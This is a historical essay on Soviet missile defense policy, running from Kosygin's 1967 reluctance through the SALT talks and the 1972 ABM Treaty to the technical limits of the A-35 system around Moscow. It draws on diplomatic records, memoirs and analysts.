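Official claims about the technology had also changed. In 1960 Khrushchev and his defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, both said that nothing could stop a ballistic missile. In March 1961 Soviet engineers intercepted one of their own missiles over Kazakhstan. *Pravda told the truth* (Tigay, 2012) says this success convinced the leadership to expand the program. That October Malinovsky told a party congress that the problem of destroying missiles in flight had been solved. By 1966 he was claiming only that Soviet defenses could destroy "many" missiles.

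#### Invasion and the air defense service

The German invasion of 1941 had led to the deaths of some 27 million Soviet citizens, and Soviet leaders still worried about Germany. During the London visit, Kosygin said that West Germany should sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons "whether she wants this or not", according to the State Department's *Kosygin's Remarks on Non-Proliferation in London* (1967). Some of the historians Tigay surveys trace the preoccupation with external threats back to the Russian Empire. This evidence is indirect, since it doesn't show a Soviet leader giving 1941 as a reason to build interceptors. But it helps explain why a proposal to deliberately leave the population undefended would have sounded perverse in Moscow.

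Missile defense also had the support of a powerful institution, the Soviet air defense service, which was equal in standing to the army or the navy. In February 1963 Malinovsky announced that the service's troops had become antimissile as well as antiaircraft forces. A ban on missile defense would have taken away this newest mission. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who had commanded the service, went on to head the General Staff. The historian Victor Gobarev, quoted by Tigay, attributes the decision to build missile defenses to lobbying by the marshals, with support from key figures in the arms industry and later from most of the Politburo.

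In January 1967 General Pavel Batov, a former deputy defense minister, told the American army attaché in Moscow that the high command was "unanimous" in considering missile defense essential and had recommended deploying it three or four years earlier. Generals do not usually reveal their disagreements to foreign attachés, so "unanimous" may be an overstatement. But the CIA analysts who compiled these remarks found that Soviet officers were often credible in private, although they tended to exaggerate what their weapons could do.

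#### Limiting damage in a war

American officials wanted above all to prevent a nuclear war by making retaliation certain, but Soviet military writers also considered how their country would survive one. In the 1963 edition of *Military Strategy*, Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky called the reliable defense of the rear against nuclear attack a key problem for Soviet strategy. A year later, he and Major General Cherednichenko wrote that missile and air defense would be one of the main types of action in a nuclear war. In a 1965 book on the use of missiles in combat, V. T. Surikov recommended destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could fire them.

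Under such a doctrine, offense and defense both reduce the number of enemy warheads that get through. Suppose the enemy has 1,000 warheads. If Soviet missiles destroy 600 of them on the ground and interceptors stop half of the remaining 400, 200 get through. Without the interceptors, all 400 would. A Soviet officer who planned this way would not consider it provocative to want both kinds of weapon, but an American planner could not easily have distinguished the officer's preparations from those for a first strike.

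In private, some senior officers came closer to the American view. Marshal Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, told the attaché in late 1966 that an enemy could overcome any defense to some extent. He said neither side could seriously consider attacking the other because each could destroy the other. Batov argued that even an incomplete defense would guarantee the survival of part of the Soviet retaliatory force. This argument about second-strike capability has some merit for a system around Moscow, where the people who would order retaliation worked. At least two of these officers valued defense while accepting that some missiles would get through, so the published doctrine is an uncertain guide to what they believed.

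#### China

China had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Kosygin told the British that the Chinese had stopped building housing and cut already low wages to get such weapons, and that this "certainly did not suit the Soviet Union". He was arguing for general nuclear disarmament at the time and did not offer China as a reason for missile defense.

Defending against China would still have been a sensible reason. Missile defenses might stop a handful of simple missiles even if thousands of warheads and decoys would overwhelm them, and China could reach much of the Soviet Union with shorter-range missiles than it would need against the United States. American officials found the same reasoning persuasive for their own country. In *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council* (1967), Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies in March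 that the chances of an effective defense against Chinese missiles looked very good for some years.

China probably does not explain why the Soviet program began. According to Batov, the high command recommended deployment in 1963 or early 1964, before China's first nuclear test, and research had started well before that. At most, China gave Moscow another reason to keep the defenses it was already building. Thompson guessed after Glassboro that China was the difficulty, but this is unconfirmed.

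### Whom would a ban have favored?

In 1967 the United States was well ahead in ICBMs but had not deployed a missile defense, while the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow. A ban on defenses alone would have stopped the Soviet project and left the American lead in missiles intact. In a passage reproduced in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Timerbaev called it understandable that Moscow wanted to discuss offensive weapons when talks finally began, because the United States had a "huge advantage" in them while the Soviet Union was making progress in missile defense.

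Even people without access to Soviet secrets could see the difficulty. In April 1967, Evan Luard, a Labour member of the House of Commons, suggested to Brown in the House that Moscow was unlikely to give up missile defense without some assurance about Western offensive missiles (Hansard, 1967).

By McNamara's reasoning, however, the weaker side had more to gain from a mutual ban. If an American first strike destroyed 80 percent of about 600 Soviet missile warheads, the Soviet Union would have 120 left for retaliation, and 100 perfect American interceptors would reduce the number arriving to 20. If a Soviet first strike destroyed half of the 1,566 American warheads, 100 equally perfect Soviet interceptors would still let 683 through. Soviet suspicion therefore made more sense given the two countries' programs in early 1967, when interceptors were going in around Moscow and the United States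 had none, than it would if the Americans were about to build a defense of their own.

Some Americans suspected the Soviets of the opposite trick. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1967) published that October argued that Moscow's best strategy would be to persuade Washington to keep postponing missile defense in return for similar Soviet restraint. The Soviets could then enlarge their offensive forces while American forces stayed the same. Both suspicions were reasonable, because a ban on defenses alone would have left each side free to build more offensive missiles, and neither could be sure whether the other would.

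Adding offensive weapons to the talks would not by itself have solved Moscow's problem, because a freeze at 1967 levels would have preserved the American lead. The Soviet Union was adding ICBMs quickly, so its leaders had a reason to wait before freezing anything. It is less clear whether they were consciously waiting in 1967. Kosygin told the British that getting rid of nuclear weapons would become harder and more expensive the longer governments delayed, but he was talking about total abolition, which committed him to very little.

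The American proposal Kosygin was reacting to also included offensive weapons. Dobrynin had told Rusk on 18 January that the Soviet government would listen to American suggestions if they covered both offensive and defensive systems. On 27 January, according to Cleveland, Thompson passed on a message from Johnson telling Kosygin that the United States was ready to consider both. Within two weeks, in London, Kosygin described the American position as no missile defenses and more offensive weapons.

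### Did Kosygin understand the argument?

According to a 2020 article in The Foreign Service Journal, Kosygin and his colleagues were baffled at Glassboro because nuclear doctrine belonged strictly to the military. The summit was, in the article's words, "doubtless the first time" that the party leadership had heard anything in detail about the relationship between nuclear offense and defense.

The London record makes this very hard to accept as it stands. Four months before Glassboro, Kosygin heard the arms-race argument from Brown, said he understood it, restated it correctly and then raised a relevant objection. His words reached Weiss through an interpreter and a British note-taker, and a politician may claim to understand an argument merely to end a lecture. But the restatement and the objection suggest that Kosygin did understand it.

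The Soviet government had also heard the argument against missile defense for years. William Foster, the American arms control director, raised the idea of renouncing large missile defenses with Dobrynin over lunch in January 1964, according to Dobrynin's memoir, as quoted by Nazarkin. That June, Soviet delegates to a joint study group on disarmament argued that "the defense can catch up with the offense". Soviet scholars and officials also met Western critics of missile defense at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons. Cleveland observed that the Soviet participants had understood the arguments well enough to publish rebuttals.

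Soviet officers could reason the same way when it suited them. Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the Soviet rocket forces, wrote in 1963 that existing defenses could not ward off a missile attack, partly because defenders could hardly tell a nuclear-armed missile from a dummy. Colonel General Vladimir Tolubko wrote the same year that every action produces a counteraction. McNamara could have agreed with that principle, but Tolubko was using it to explain why offensive missiles had led to missile defenses.

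The Foreign Service Journal is more convincing about the division of knowledge between party and military, which fits Dobrynin's complaint that he could not answer the technical case in Moscow. Kosygin may have known the general argument without having seen the calculations. He may also never have heard all of it. In London Brown talked about the arms spiral, and neither Weiss's notes nor the summaries of Glassboro record anyone telling Kosygin that a defense works best for the side that strikes first. Washington was not pressing that point with its allies either. Cleveland told them that if both sides deployed defenses, neither should be tempted to strike first.

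### Had Moscow made up its mind?

If Kosygin understood the argument about arms races, he may have rejected it. His language in London and at the news conference supports this interpretation, as does his belief that money saved on defense would pay for missiles. The interpretation fits less well with his statement that he did not want to develop missile defenses, or with his letter of 27 February agreeing to continue the exchange of views.

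The other possibility is that Kosygin had no agreed position to bring to a negotiation. He told the British that his government had taken no final decision. If that was literally true, the undecided question could have been how far to extend the missile defense system or whether to bargain over it, but not whether to build any defense, because deployment around Moscow was already under way. According to Anderson, Western diplomats in Moscow believed that Kosygin had still not decided how to answer Johnson when he left for Britain. *Pravda* published a friendlier version of his remarks six days after he made them, which also suggests that the position was still changing.

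The military seemed more settled in its view. In January 1967 Major General Chernyshev, an aide to Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, told the American attaché that there could "hardly be any agreement" because deployment was already well advanced. He added that "the political people" might reach one, though he did not think they would. Chernyshev was apparently giving his own expectation rather than describing a settled government policy against talks.

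Later reports also described a divided leadership, but they offer little evidence. In September 1967 Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, published speculation from London that Brezhnev and the commanders might push for more arms, while Kosygin preferred consumer goods. The Spectator's *The superpowers stretch out a hand* found that Soviet military writers in 1968 still insisted on defense as well as deterrence and on a strategy for winning a nuclear war, though it warned against exaggerating their strength.

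Kosygin's refusal at Glassboro to set a date for talks suggests that the Soviet government had not agreed to them merely to delay an American deployment while keeping its own defenses. Johnson had said publicly that he was holding back Nike-X while he explored an agreement, so a friendly letter could have gained time without giving anything up. But setting a date would have served that aim better, because talks could have gone on for years while construction continued around Moscow. Refusing to set one made an American deployment more likely. The refusal is easier to understand if Kosygin disliked the American argument and his government had not yet decided what it was prepared to negotiate.

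## How did Moscow get from refusal to a treaty?

Kosygin left Glassboro on 25 June 1967 without naming a date for talks. Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty 59 months later, on 26 May 1972. The two governments negotiated for only about half of that time, and delays that had little to do with missile defense took up much of the rest.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to talk | June 1967 – July 1968 | 12 | Vietnam, the Middle East, an undecided Soviet government |
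| Beginning the talks | July 1968 – November 1969 | 17 | The invasion of Czechoslovakia, a new American president |
| Negotiating | November 1969 – May 1972 | 30 | Whether to limit offensive missiles too, and how many sites to allow |

### Agreeing to talk

Washington approached Moscow again in September 1967 and found little interest, according to an internal history by the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, or ACDA (2025). On 22 January 1968 Johnson wrote to Kosygin that he was not seeking a military advantage, and again got no immediate answer.

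The Americans had not settled what to propose either. In April 1968 Charles Bohlen, a senior State Department official, suggested banning new fixed land-based missile launchers and limiting missile defenses, with each side checking compliance by its own means. William Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought Moscow would see this as heavily favoring the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected for different reasons. They wanted any agreement to preserve American numerical superiority, leave the United States free to modernize its forces, and provide some way to verify compliance beyond American intelligence. The 1972 accords met only the condition about modernization.

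Meanwhile the two governments were finishing a treaty under which countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them. Many of those countries wanted the nuclear powers to promise something in return. As late as May 1968, Soviet negotiators rejected an American proposal to mention limits on strategic missiles in the treaty's disarmament article. A few weeks later, the Soviet government agreed to hold talks on such limits.

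The State Department editors trace the agreement through four letters. On 2 May Johnson proposed announcing talks during the United Nations debate on the non-proliferation treaty. Kosygin replied on 21 June that he hoped for a more concrete exchange of views "before long". Johnson wrote back the next day suggesting 1 July, when the treaty would open for signature, and Kosygin accepted on 27 June. The same day, Gromyko told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that the government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The announcement followed on 1 July.

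Nazarkin thinks the two governments chose the date of the announcement deliberately, to acknowledge that they bore the main responsibility for nuclear disarmament. ACDA also credits progress on non-proliferation, along with calmer conditions in the Middle East. The non-proliferation treaty explains the date better than the decision to talk. At Glassboro Kosygin had insisted that Vietnam and the Middle East come first, and a year later neither conflict had ended.

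### Beginning the talks

Johnson wanted to open the talks himself. According to *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador*, Rusk told Dobrynin on 1 July that the president hoped to meet Kosygin later that month, perhaps in Geneva or Leningrad. Dobrynin raised no objection but could not offer a date.

The Soviet government was soon ready to begin talks. Kosygin (1968), in *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, wrote to Johnson on 18 August about limiting and then reducing both offensive delivery systems and missile defenses, and welcomed Johnson's agreement on timing. The next day, according to the Office of the Historian, Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad for early October. On 20 August Kosygin proposed that delegations start work in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned to announce the summit on 21 August.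 But on the night of the 20th, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its Communist government's reforms, and Johnson postponed the announcement.

Without the invasion, the talks would probably have begun more than thirteen months earlier. Johnson kept trying for a summit through the autumn, and Moscow responded well to the idea. In late November, after Richard Nixon won the election, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford urged Johnson to press on because "it could be a year before a Nixon team is ready to do this". Nixon let Moscow know that he seriously objected to a meeting before he took office, and Johnson gave up in December.

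Clifford's guess was almost exactly right. Under Nixon, government agencies spent the spring of 1969 studying possible agreements. Burr (2001) explains in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also hoped to tie arms control to Soviet help in Vietnam and the Middle East. In *SALT Begins*, Tal dates the end of that hope to the spring of 1970. Washington said in June 1969 that it was ready to start talks, but Moscow added to the delay by taking until October to accept a date. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969.

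### The Soviet change of position

The first round was exploratory and lasted five weeks. Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, expressed concern that missile defenses were destabilizing, which was close to what McNamara had told Kosygin. Kissinger reported this to Nixon in January 1970 but thought the Soviets most likely still wanted a limited system against attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on."

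In April 1970, when the talks moved to Vienna, the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital. The Soviet delegation showed interest within days. By 28 April, US Defense Secretary Melvin Laird was worried that news of the Soviet response would leak and turn Congress against Safeguard, the missile defense program Nixon had announced a year earlier. Safeguard was to have 12 sites. The first two, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, would protect ICBM silos.

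The American offer was strange. It would have let the Soviets keep the defense they were building around Moscow, while the Americans would have given up both of their planned sites for one in Washington that Congress might never fund. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse, which would have strengthened their case for more Safeguard sites, but he admits that the proposal's origins are unclear. In August 1971 Kissinger himself told Harold Brown, a member of the American delegation, that he could not understand how the US government had come to accept the idea.

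The terms were therefore good for Moscow, which could accept them without believing McNamara. Even so, the Soviets agreed to forgo a nationwide defense, which their generals had called essential in 1967, and they reaffirmed that position in August 1970. The change was visible 34 months after Glassboro, and negotiators spent most of the remaining 25 months before the treaty on other questions.

### How the two sides changed places

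After the delegations had largely agreed on missile defense, they got stuck on offensive weapons. The Soviets wanted to count American nuclear-armed aircraft based in and around Europe, because these could reach Soviet territory. The Americans refused, and the talks stalled from autumn 1970 into spring 1971. Moscow began to press for an agreement on missile defense alone.

At Glassboro Kosygin had objected that such a deal would leave everyone free to build offensive weapons. The Pentagon was now making the same objection. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, explained it to Dmitri Ustinov, the party secretary in charge of the arms industry, in *Memorandum from Andropov to Ustinov, Regarding US Positions in the Anti-Ballistic Missile* (1971). He reported that American defense officials feared the Soviet Union would keep adding submarines and large SS-9 missiles until it could destroy most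 American ICBMs in a first strike. He also saw that the Soviet proposal embarrassed Nixon, because it closely resembled the American one and Nixon could not easily give up Safeguard after working hard to persuade Congress to fund it.

Andropov's information was sometimes out of date. He predicted that Washington might propose that the United States keep Safeguard while the Soviet Union defended only Moscow, but the American delegation had formally offered much the same thing three weeks earlier. His memorandum is more useful as evidence of how Soviet officials understood American politics than as a guide to the negotiations.

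Participants remembered the opening positions differently. Timerbaev, quoted by Nazarkin, recalled that the Americans mainly wanted limits on defense and the Soviets mainly wanted limits on offense. In *Interview with Yuriy Lebedev, 1986*, Lebedev, who had been a military expert at the talks, said that both delegations had begun with offensive weapons and only later recognized missile defense as the main problem.

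Timerbaev's description of the American position fits Johnson's government better than Nixon's. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defense was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective after an American first strike. He worried that a president facing a stronger Soviet deterrent might lose his resolve in a crisis. McNamara had wanted a ban precisely because it would secure both sides' ability to retaliate. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to trade Safeguard for limits on Soviet missiles.

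American priorities changed with the president, and the balance of forces had also changed. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in ICBMs, according to Russian Life (2007), and was still building, so a freeze on offensive missiles would now interrupt a Soviet program more than an American one.

Kissinger and Dobrynin broke the deadlock in private talks that began in January 1971, which the American delegation did not know about. In early May Semenov raised a similar bargain with Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator. Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May and accused Moscow of bad faith. Burr concludes that Kissinger cared less about solving the problem than about making sure Nixon got the credit.

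On 20 May 1971 Nixon announced that the two governments would work out a treaty on missile defense and, at the same time, a more limited agreement on offensive missiles. This gave Moscow its separate treaty and Washington a freeze on offensive missiles. Kissinger, apparently without much thought, had let Dobrynin leave submarine-launched missiles out of the freeze, and he spent part of the next year getting them back in.

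### Bargaining over the sites

Most of the final year went on details. The table shows how the main proposals for defended sites changed.

| Date | Proposed by | The United States could defend | The Soviet Union could defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States | Its capital | Its capital |
| August 1970 | United States, as an alternative | Nothing | Nothing |
| March 1971 | United States | Four ICBM fields | Its capital |
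| July 1971 | United States | Its capital or three ICBM fields | Its capital or three ICBM fields |
| August 1971 | United States | Its capital or two ICBM fields | Its capital or two ICBM fields |
| September 1971 | Soviet Union | Its capital and one ICBM field | Its capital and one ICBM field |
| Early April 1972 | Soviet Union | Its capital and one ICBM field | Its capital and two ICBM fields |
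| Late April 1972 | Both | Its capital and one ICBM field | Its capital and one ICBM field |

The Soviets thought it absurd that the offer gave the Americans four sites and them one, and they asked why the Americans would not return to their earlier idea. The military case for the extra American sites was weak. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's advisers had estimated that, against the worst threat they foresaw for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more ICBMs than no defense. Kissinger admitted to Brown that he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites. He held out for them because the administration had asked Congress to fund them and because he thought they put pressure on Moscow.

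Two Soviet officials and usually two American ones did much of the drafting together. The Soviets, Oleg Grinevsky and Nikolai Kishilov, secretly wore recorders so that their military could check that they had given nothing away. In April 1972, on a flight back from a skiing trip to Lapland, they and the American Raymond Garthoff sketched a deal on which sites each side could defend. The Soviets wanted to defend two missile fields because theirs held fewer launchers than the American ones. Garthoff suggested, as his personal view, that each side defend its capital and one field.

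Brezhnev read this formula to Kissinger in Moscow on 22 April as a response to an American proposal. Kissinger was irritated that his own delegation had reached it before he did, but he accepted it. The Soviets had proposed the same arrangement the previous September.

Nixon arrived in Moscow a month later to finish the agreements, two weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbors. Brezhnev told him on 23 May that the decision to hold the summit "had not been easy", according to the State Department record. Soviet leaders went ahead despite this sharp escalation, which suggests that Vietnam had been an obstacle in 1967 only because they then had less to gain from an agreement. Kosygin took part in the talks and argued for settling the matter quickly, while the two countries still had a near monopoly on nuclear weapons.

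### What the treaty required

The treaty combined a broad promise with detailed restrictions. In its first article, each country promised not to deploy a defense of its national territory or "provide a base for such a defense" (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972).

The Soviets had proposed a ban on territorial defense in November 1971. The American delegation suspected that they wanted a general promise to replace specific limits on radars and future technology. Smith told Kissinger that the proposal was evidence that Moscow accepted mutual deterrence, but still wanted the specific limits.

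The treaty allowed each country up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at its capital and the same number at one ICBM field, with each site confined to a circle of 150 kilometers' radius. In a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments agreed to keep the centers of the circles at least 1,300 kilometers apart, which made it harder to join the sites into a larger defense. McNamara's planners had expected the United States to have 6,931 missile warheads by 1976. Even if each of the 200 Soviet interceptors had destroyed a warhead, they would have stopped less than 3 percent of that number.

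Radars took up much of the negotiation because a country with enough of them could add interceptors later. Brown warned, in a record published by the National Security Archive, that a large network of uncontrolled radars could become the basis of a heavy defense over a radius of 300 to 400 miles. The treaty therefore confined the capital's missile defense radars to six small complexes. The missile field could have two large radars and 18 less powerful ones. Any new early-warning radar had to be on the country's edge and face outward, which would make it of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.

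The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles. Neither side could build launchers that fired several interceptors at once or reloaded rapidly, or give antiaircraft missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles. These rules made it harder for either country to prepare a larger defense and deploy it suddenly.

Limits on future technology were more contentious. The Joint Chiefs opposed them, but Nixon accepted limits that allowed research on fixed, land-based lasers. Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet negotiator, objected that no serious treaty had ever banned something unknown. In February 1972 the delegations agreed on a separate statement that the two governments would discuss limiting components "based on other physical principles" if any appeared.

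The treaty relied for verification on national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that each country could use to observe the other from outside its territory. It barred both countries from interfering with each other's sensors or deliberately hiding what the sensors were meant to detect. A Standing Consultative Commission, with members from both governments, would take up doubts about compliance. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so Washington had dropped the Joint Chiefs' demand that verification rest on more than U.S. intelligence.

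The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardized its "supreme interests". American officials used this clause to reassure skeptics. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the United States could leave if the offensive threat to its retaliatory forces grew too great, and would meanwhile have gained time to develop a better defense of its silos.

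On 3 July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that cut the allowance to one site each, the number in the American proposal of April 1970. The Soviet Union kept Moscow, and the United States kept Grand Forks because Congress had refused to pay for a site in Washington. Each country could switch once to the other kind of site.

### What the agreements left out

The two governments signed the five-year offensive freeze, called the Interim Agreement, on the same day as the treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, it froze the number of missile launchers at 1972 levels, though either side could add submarine launchers by retiring older ones. It did not cover bombers or the American aircraft around Europe.

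The most serious omission was MIRV. Since the freeze counted launchers, a country could replace 1,000 single-warhead missiles with 1,000 three-warhead missiles and triple its warheads without breaking the freeze. The United States began doing this in 1970, during the talks, when it put its first three-warhead Minuteman III missiles into service.

MIRVs could undo part of what the treaty achieved. The treaty ensured that defenses could stop very few warheads, but when one missile can attack three silos, a first strike can destroy more of the other side's force. If MIRVs halve the share of a country's force that would survive a first strike, the country faces the same pressure to double its arsenal as if a defense could stop half the surviving warheads.

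In 1970 both governments discussed a ban on MIRVs, each on terms that suited itself. The Americans, who had been testing MIRVs since 1968, proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. That would have left the Soviets without a technology the Americans had already tested, and Moscow had always resisted inspections. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up. Neither side made much effort to compromise.

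Kissinger had little enthusiasm for a ban on MIRVs. He had told Nixon in 1969 that one would weaken American retaliation by limiting the number of warheads. But much of the original case for MIRVs had been the need to get through a large Soviet missile defense, which the treaty now ruled out. Andropov reported that Pentagon officials feared an agreement confining defenses to the capitals would strengthen opposition to MIRVs in Congress.

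Lebedev rejected the charge that Moscow had not pressed hard enough for limits on MIRVs. But the proposals he cited came from the second round of SALT, which began in November 1972, so they do not show how hard Moscow pressed before the Americans deployed MIRVs.

In London in 1967, Kosygin predicted that governments that gave up missile defense would keep building offensive weapons. They did, though not because they had saved money on defense. Washington had begun buying MIRVs years before it signed the treaty, and it kept buying them after the missile defense they were meant to overcome was no longer expected.

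## Did the Moscow system's weaknesses change Soviet minds?

In early 1967 Soviet generals called missile defense essential. By April 1970 Soviet negotiators were interested in a deal that would let them defend only Moscow. One explanation is that Soviet engineers had learned in the meantime that the A-35, the system around Moscow, could not stop a serious attack, and that they could not build anything better for the rest of the country.

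### The test of March 1961

On 4 March 1961 an experimental defense called System A, near Lake Balkhash, destroyed the warhead of an R-12 missile in flight. The interceptor carried a conventional explosive charge that threw out fragments. This success convinced Soviet leaders to expand the missile defense program.

Nikolai Ostapenko, a deputy to the chief designer, Grigory Kisunko, recalled in an interview (Ostapenko and Malashevich, *Ispoved Glavnogo konstruktora*, "Confession of a Chief Designer") that in November 1960 an interceptor flew close enough to destroy its target, but the charge failed to do so. Eleven more attempts failed because of faulty components. Yury Votintsev, who took command of the Soviet missile defense troops in 1967, wrote in his memoirs (reprinted in Pozdeev 2019, *Zona otvetstvennosti*, "Zone of Responsibility") that the following March a party drove across the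 steppe in an artillery tractor and found pieces of the warhead a kilometer or two apart.

The test showed that an interceptor could hit a single warhead when the defenders knew it was coming. That same year, within months of the test, Kisunko's engineers used System A to try out three devices for getting past a missile defense. Air Power Australia, a military analysis website, identifies one as a decoy and another as a radar jammer.

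### How the A-35 worked on paper

The government had ordered a defense for Moscow in April 1958. An interception would have gone as follows:

1. Early-warning radars on the edge of the Soviet Union, which NATO called Hen House, detect the missiles.
2. Long-range radars near Moscow pick up the incoming objects while they are still far away.
3. Computers distinguish the warhead from the spent body of its missile, work out its path and choose a point at which to meet it.
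4. One of the firing complexes around the city takes over. It has one radar to follow the target, two to guide interceptors, and eight Galosh interceptors.
5. An interceptor flies to the meeting point, above the atmosphere, and explodes a nuclear warhead of several megatons.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) describes the Hen House early-warning radars as part of Moscow's A-35 system, but Ostapenko insisted that the early-warning network had nothing to do with it. If he was right, the radars near Moscow would have had to find their targets without help.

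The nuclear warhead made the design simpler. To destroy a target with fragments, an interceptor had to pass within 50 to 75 meters of it, and System A needed three radars to guide it that accurately. A nuclear explosion can destroy a target from much farther away, so one guidance radar was enough. According to Votintsev, this allowed the designers to halve the number of firing complexes, from 32 in the 1961 design to 16 in the 1964 design. That first reduction came from a more powerful weapon, so it is not evidence that anyone had lost confidence in the system.

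### Where it broke down

The A-35's designers planned for a small attack by single-warhead missiles. Ostapenko recalled that the Defense Ministry's 1959 specification required the system to stop eight. This was a reasonable starting point. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, estimates in a chapter of Carnegie's *Missile Defense* (2013) that at the end of 1960 the United States had only about 70 ballistic missiles that could threaten Soviet territory. Five years later it had 800 Minuteman ICBMs and about 380 missiles on submarines.

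An attacker could defeat the system by saturation, sending more warheads at once than its radars could handle, or by exhaustion, sending enough to use up the interceptors. The Soviets eventually finished eight firing complexes with 64 interceptors. Each complex had one radar for tracking targets, so three Minuteman III missiles could have saturated the system with nine warheads arriving together. Even if the complexes could have dealt with warheads one after another and never missed, 22 Minuteman IIIs carried enough warheads to use up every interceptor.

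If each of the finished system's 64 interceptors had destroyed a warhead, the system would have stopped 4 percent of the American missile warheads of 1967. The early design allowed for firing up to eight interceptors at each incoming missile, and at that rate the system would have stopped half of one percent.

Decoys made matters worse because the Galosh, unlike the American Sprint, had to intercept its target before the atmosphere could separate decoys from real warheads. Ostapenko said that the 1959 specification had not anticipated either decoys or missiles with several warheads.

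Radar blackout was probably not what discouraged Moscow most, since Podvig and Votintsev put much more weight on decoys and multiple warheads. Blackout can occur when a nuclear explosion at high altitude leaves a region of charged particles that absorbs or bends radar waves. The Union of Concerned Scientists lists it among the A-35's weaknesses, but according to Air Power Australia, five Soviet nuclear explosions at altitudes of 80 to 300 kilometers did not stop System A from working. Those tests are a poor guide to a war in which the interceptors' own warheads would have been exploding in quick succession.

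Votintsev described another problem that an outsider could easily have missed. The launchers stood in the open in a densely populated region. He considered it unacceptable to keep interceptors with corrosive fuel and powerful nuclear charges on them permanently, because an accident or sabotage could have contaminated the area. Without loaded launchers, the system would have been of little use against a surprise attack.

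### What the Soviet reviews found

Some officers doubted the A-35 from the start. According to Podvig's Carnegie chapter, Defense Ministry representatives criticized the design in 1959 and 1960 as too complicated and not effective enough. A commission met in the autumn of 1962 to judge a fuller version of the design, and the debate became heated. Votintsev recounted that the chairman, General Pavel Batitsky, asked Kisunko whether he would let them down. Kisunko swore he would not, and Batitsky told everyone else in the room to be quiet, then hugged and kissed Kisunko. Votintsev was serving in Central Asia at the time, so he must have heard this secondhand.

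Soviet leaders stopped two plans to defend most or all of the country. The missile designer Vladimir Chelomey proposed using ICBMs as interceptors in a system called Taran. The government approved preliminary design work in May 1963 but halted it in October 1964, when Khrushchev fell from power. In November 1965 Kisunko's bureau proposed Aurora, which was supposed to stop up to 300 warheads accompanied by decoys. The Defense Council rejected it, citing the high cost and the designers' failure to deal thoroughly with decoys and similar devices. It told the bureau to prepare a new proposal and ordered work on radars that could tell real warheads from decoys.

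In 1967 a commission drawn from several government departments reviewed Aurora again, along with two new radar designs. The main flaw it found in all of them was that none could tell warheads from decoys. Officials decided not to begin experimental development of any of them. Even so, in May 1968 the government ordered more work toward a nationwide defense.

The armed forces were also committing themselves further to missile defense. On 30 March 1967 Batitsky, with great difficulty, persuaded the General Staff to approve a new branch of troops for missile and space defense. The General Staff set aside 50,000 people for it. Votintsev took command in May. While inspecting a site in Klin on 31 May, he heard Kisunko tell the builders that they were five months behind. A few days later, about two weeks before Kosygin flew to New York, a general who worked on procurement told Votintsev that the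 real delay in the new systems was two to four years. Votintsev does not say whether Kosygin knew about the delay.

Further consultations in 1968 and 1969 found the state of missile defense unsatisfactory. The decisive review ran from late 1969 to early 1970 and included the chief designers, the military and members of the Academy of Sciences. In Podvig's account, it confirmed that the Soviet Union could not build a nationwide missile defense.

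In early 1968 the test-range version of the A-35 failed in its first attempt to hit a warhead, though it passed its official trials in June 1970. Later trials of the first part of the Moscow system confirmed that it could destroy a missile with a single warhead, but it could not deal with a missile that carried several. Votintsev thought this limitation had become obvious by 1971 (the printed text has "1951", evidently a misprint).

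Kisunko's team did not accept that the problem was hopeless. Ostapenko blamed hostile officials in the radio industry ministry and the party apparatus for underfunding the A-35 and breaking up its design bureau. He believed the new Argun firing complex, which he had led, would have solved the problem of picking out warheads. Its radar could have followed 100 objects at once with a new computer, but the ministry canceled the computer, and with an older model the radar could follow only 13.

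Ostapenko was defending his own project, though the feuds he described were real and could have slowed the work. But a radar can track 100 objects without identifying which are warheads. Argun was built partly to research how to identify them, so in 1970 nobody on either side of the quarrel had a solution. The United States could also send far more than 100 warheads and decoys.

### The cutback and its cost

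The full plan called for eight launch sites around Moscow, each with two firing complexes and 16 interceptors, for a total of 128 interceptors. CIA analysts, who counted each firing complex as a separate site, reported in June 1968 that the Soviets had abandoned work southeast of the city in early 1964, which left 12 complexes (State Department, *Recent Developments in the Moscow ABM System*, 1968). Work had apparently stopped on four more in the previous year. The remaining eight complexes, at four launch sites, would have 64 interceptors.

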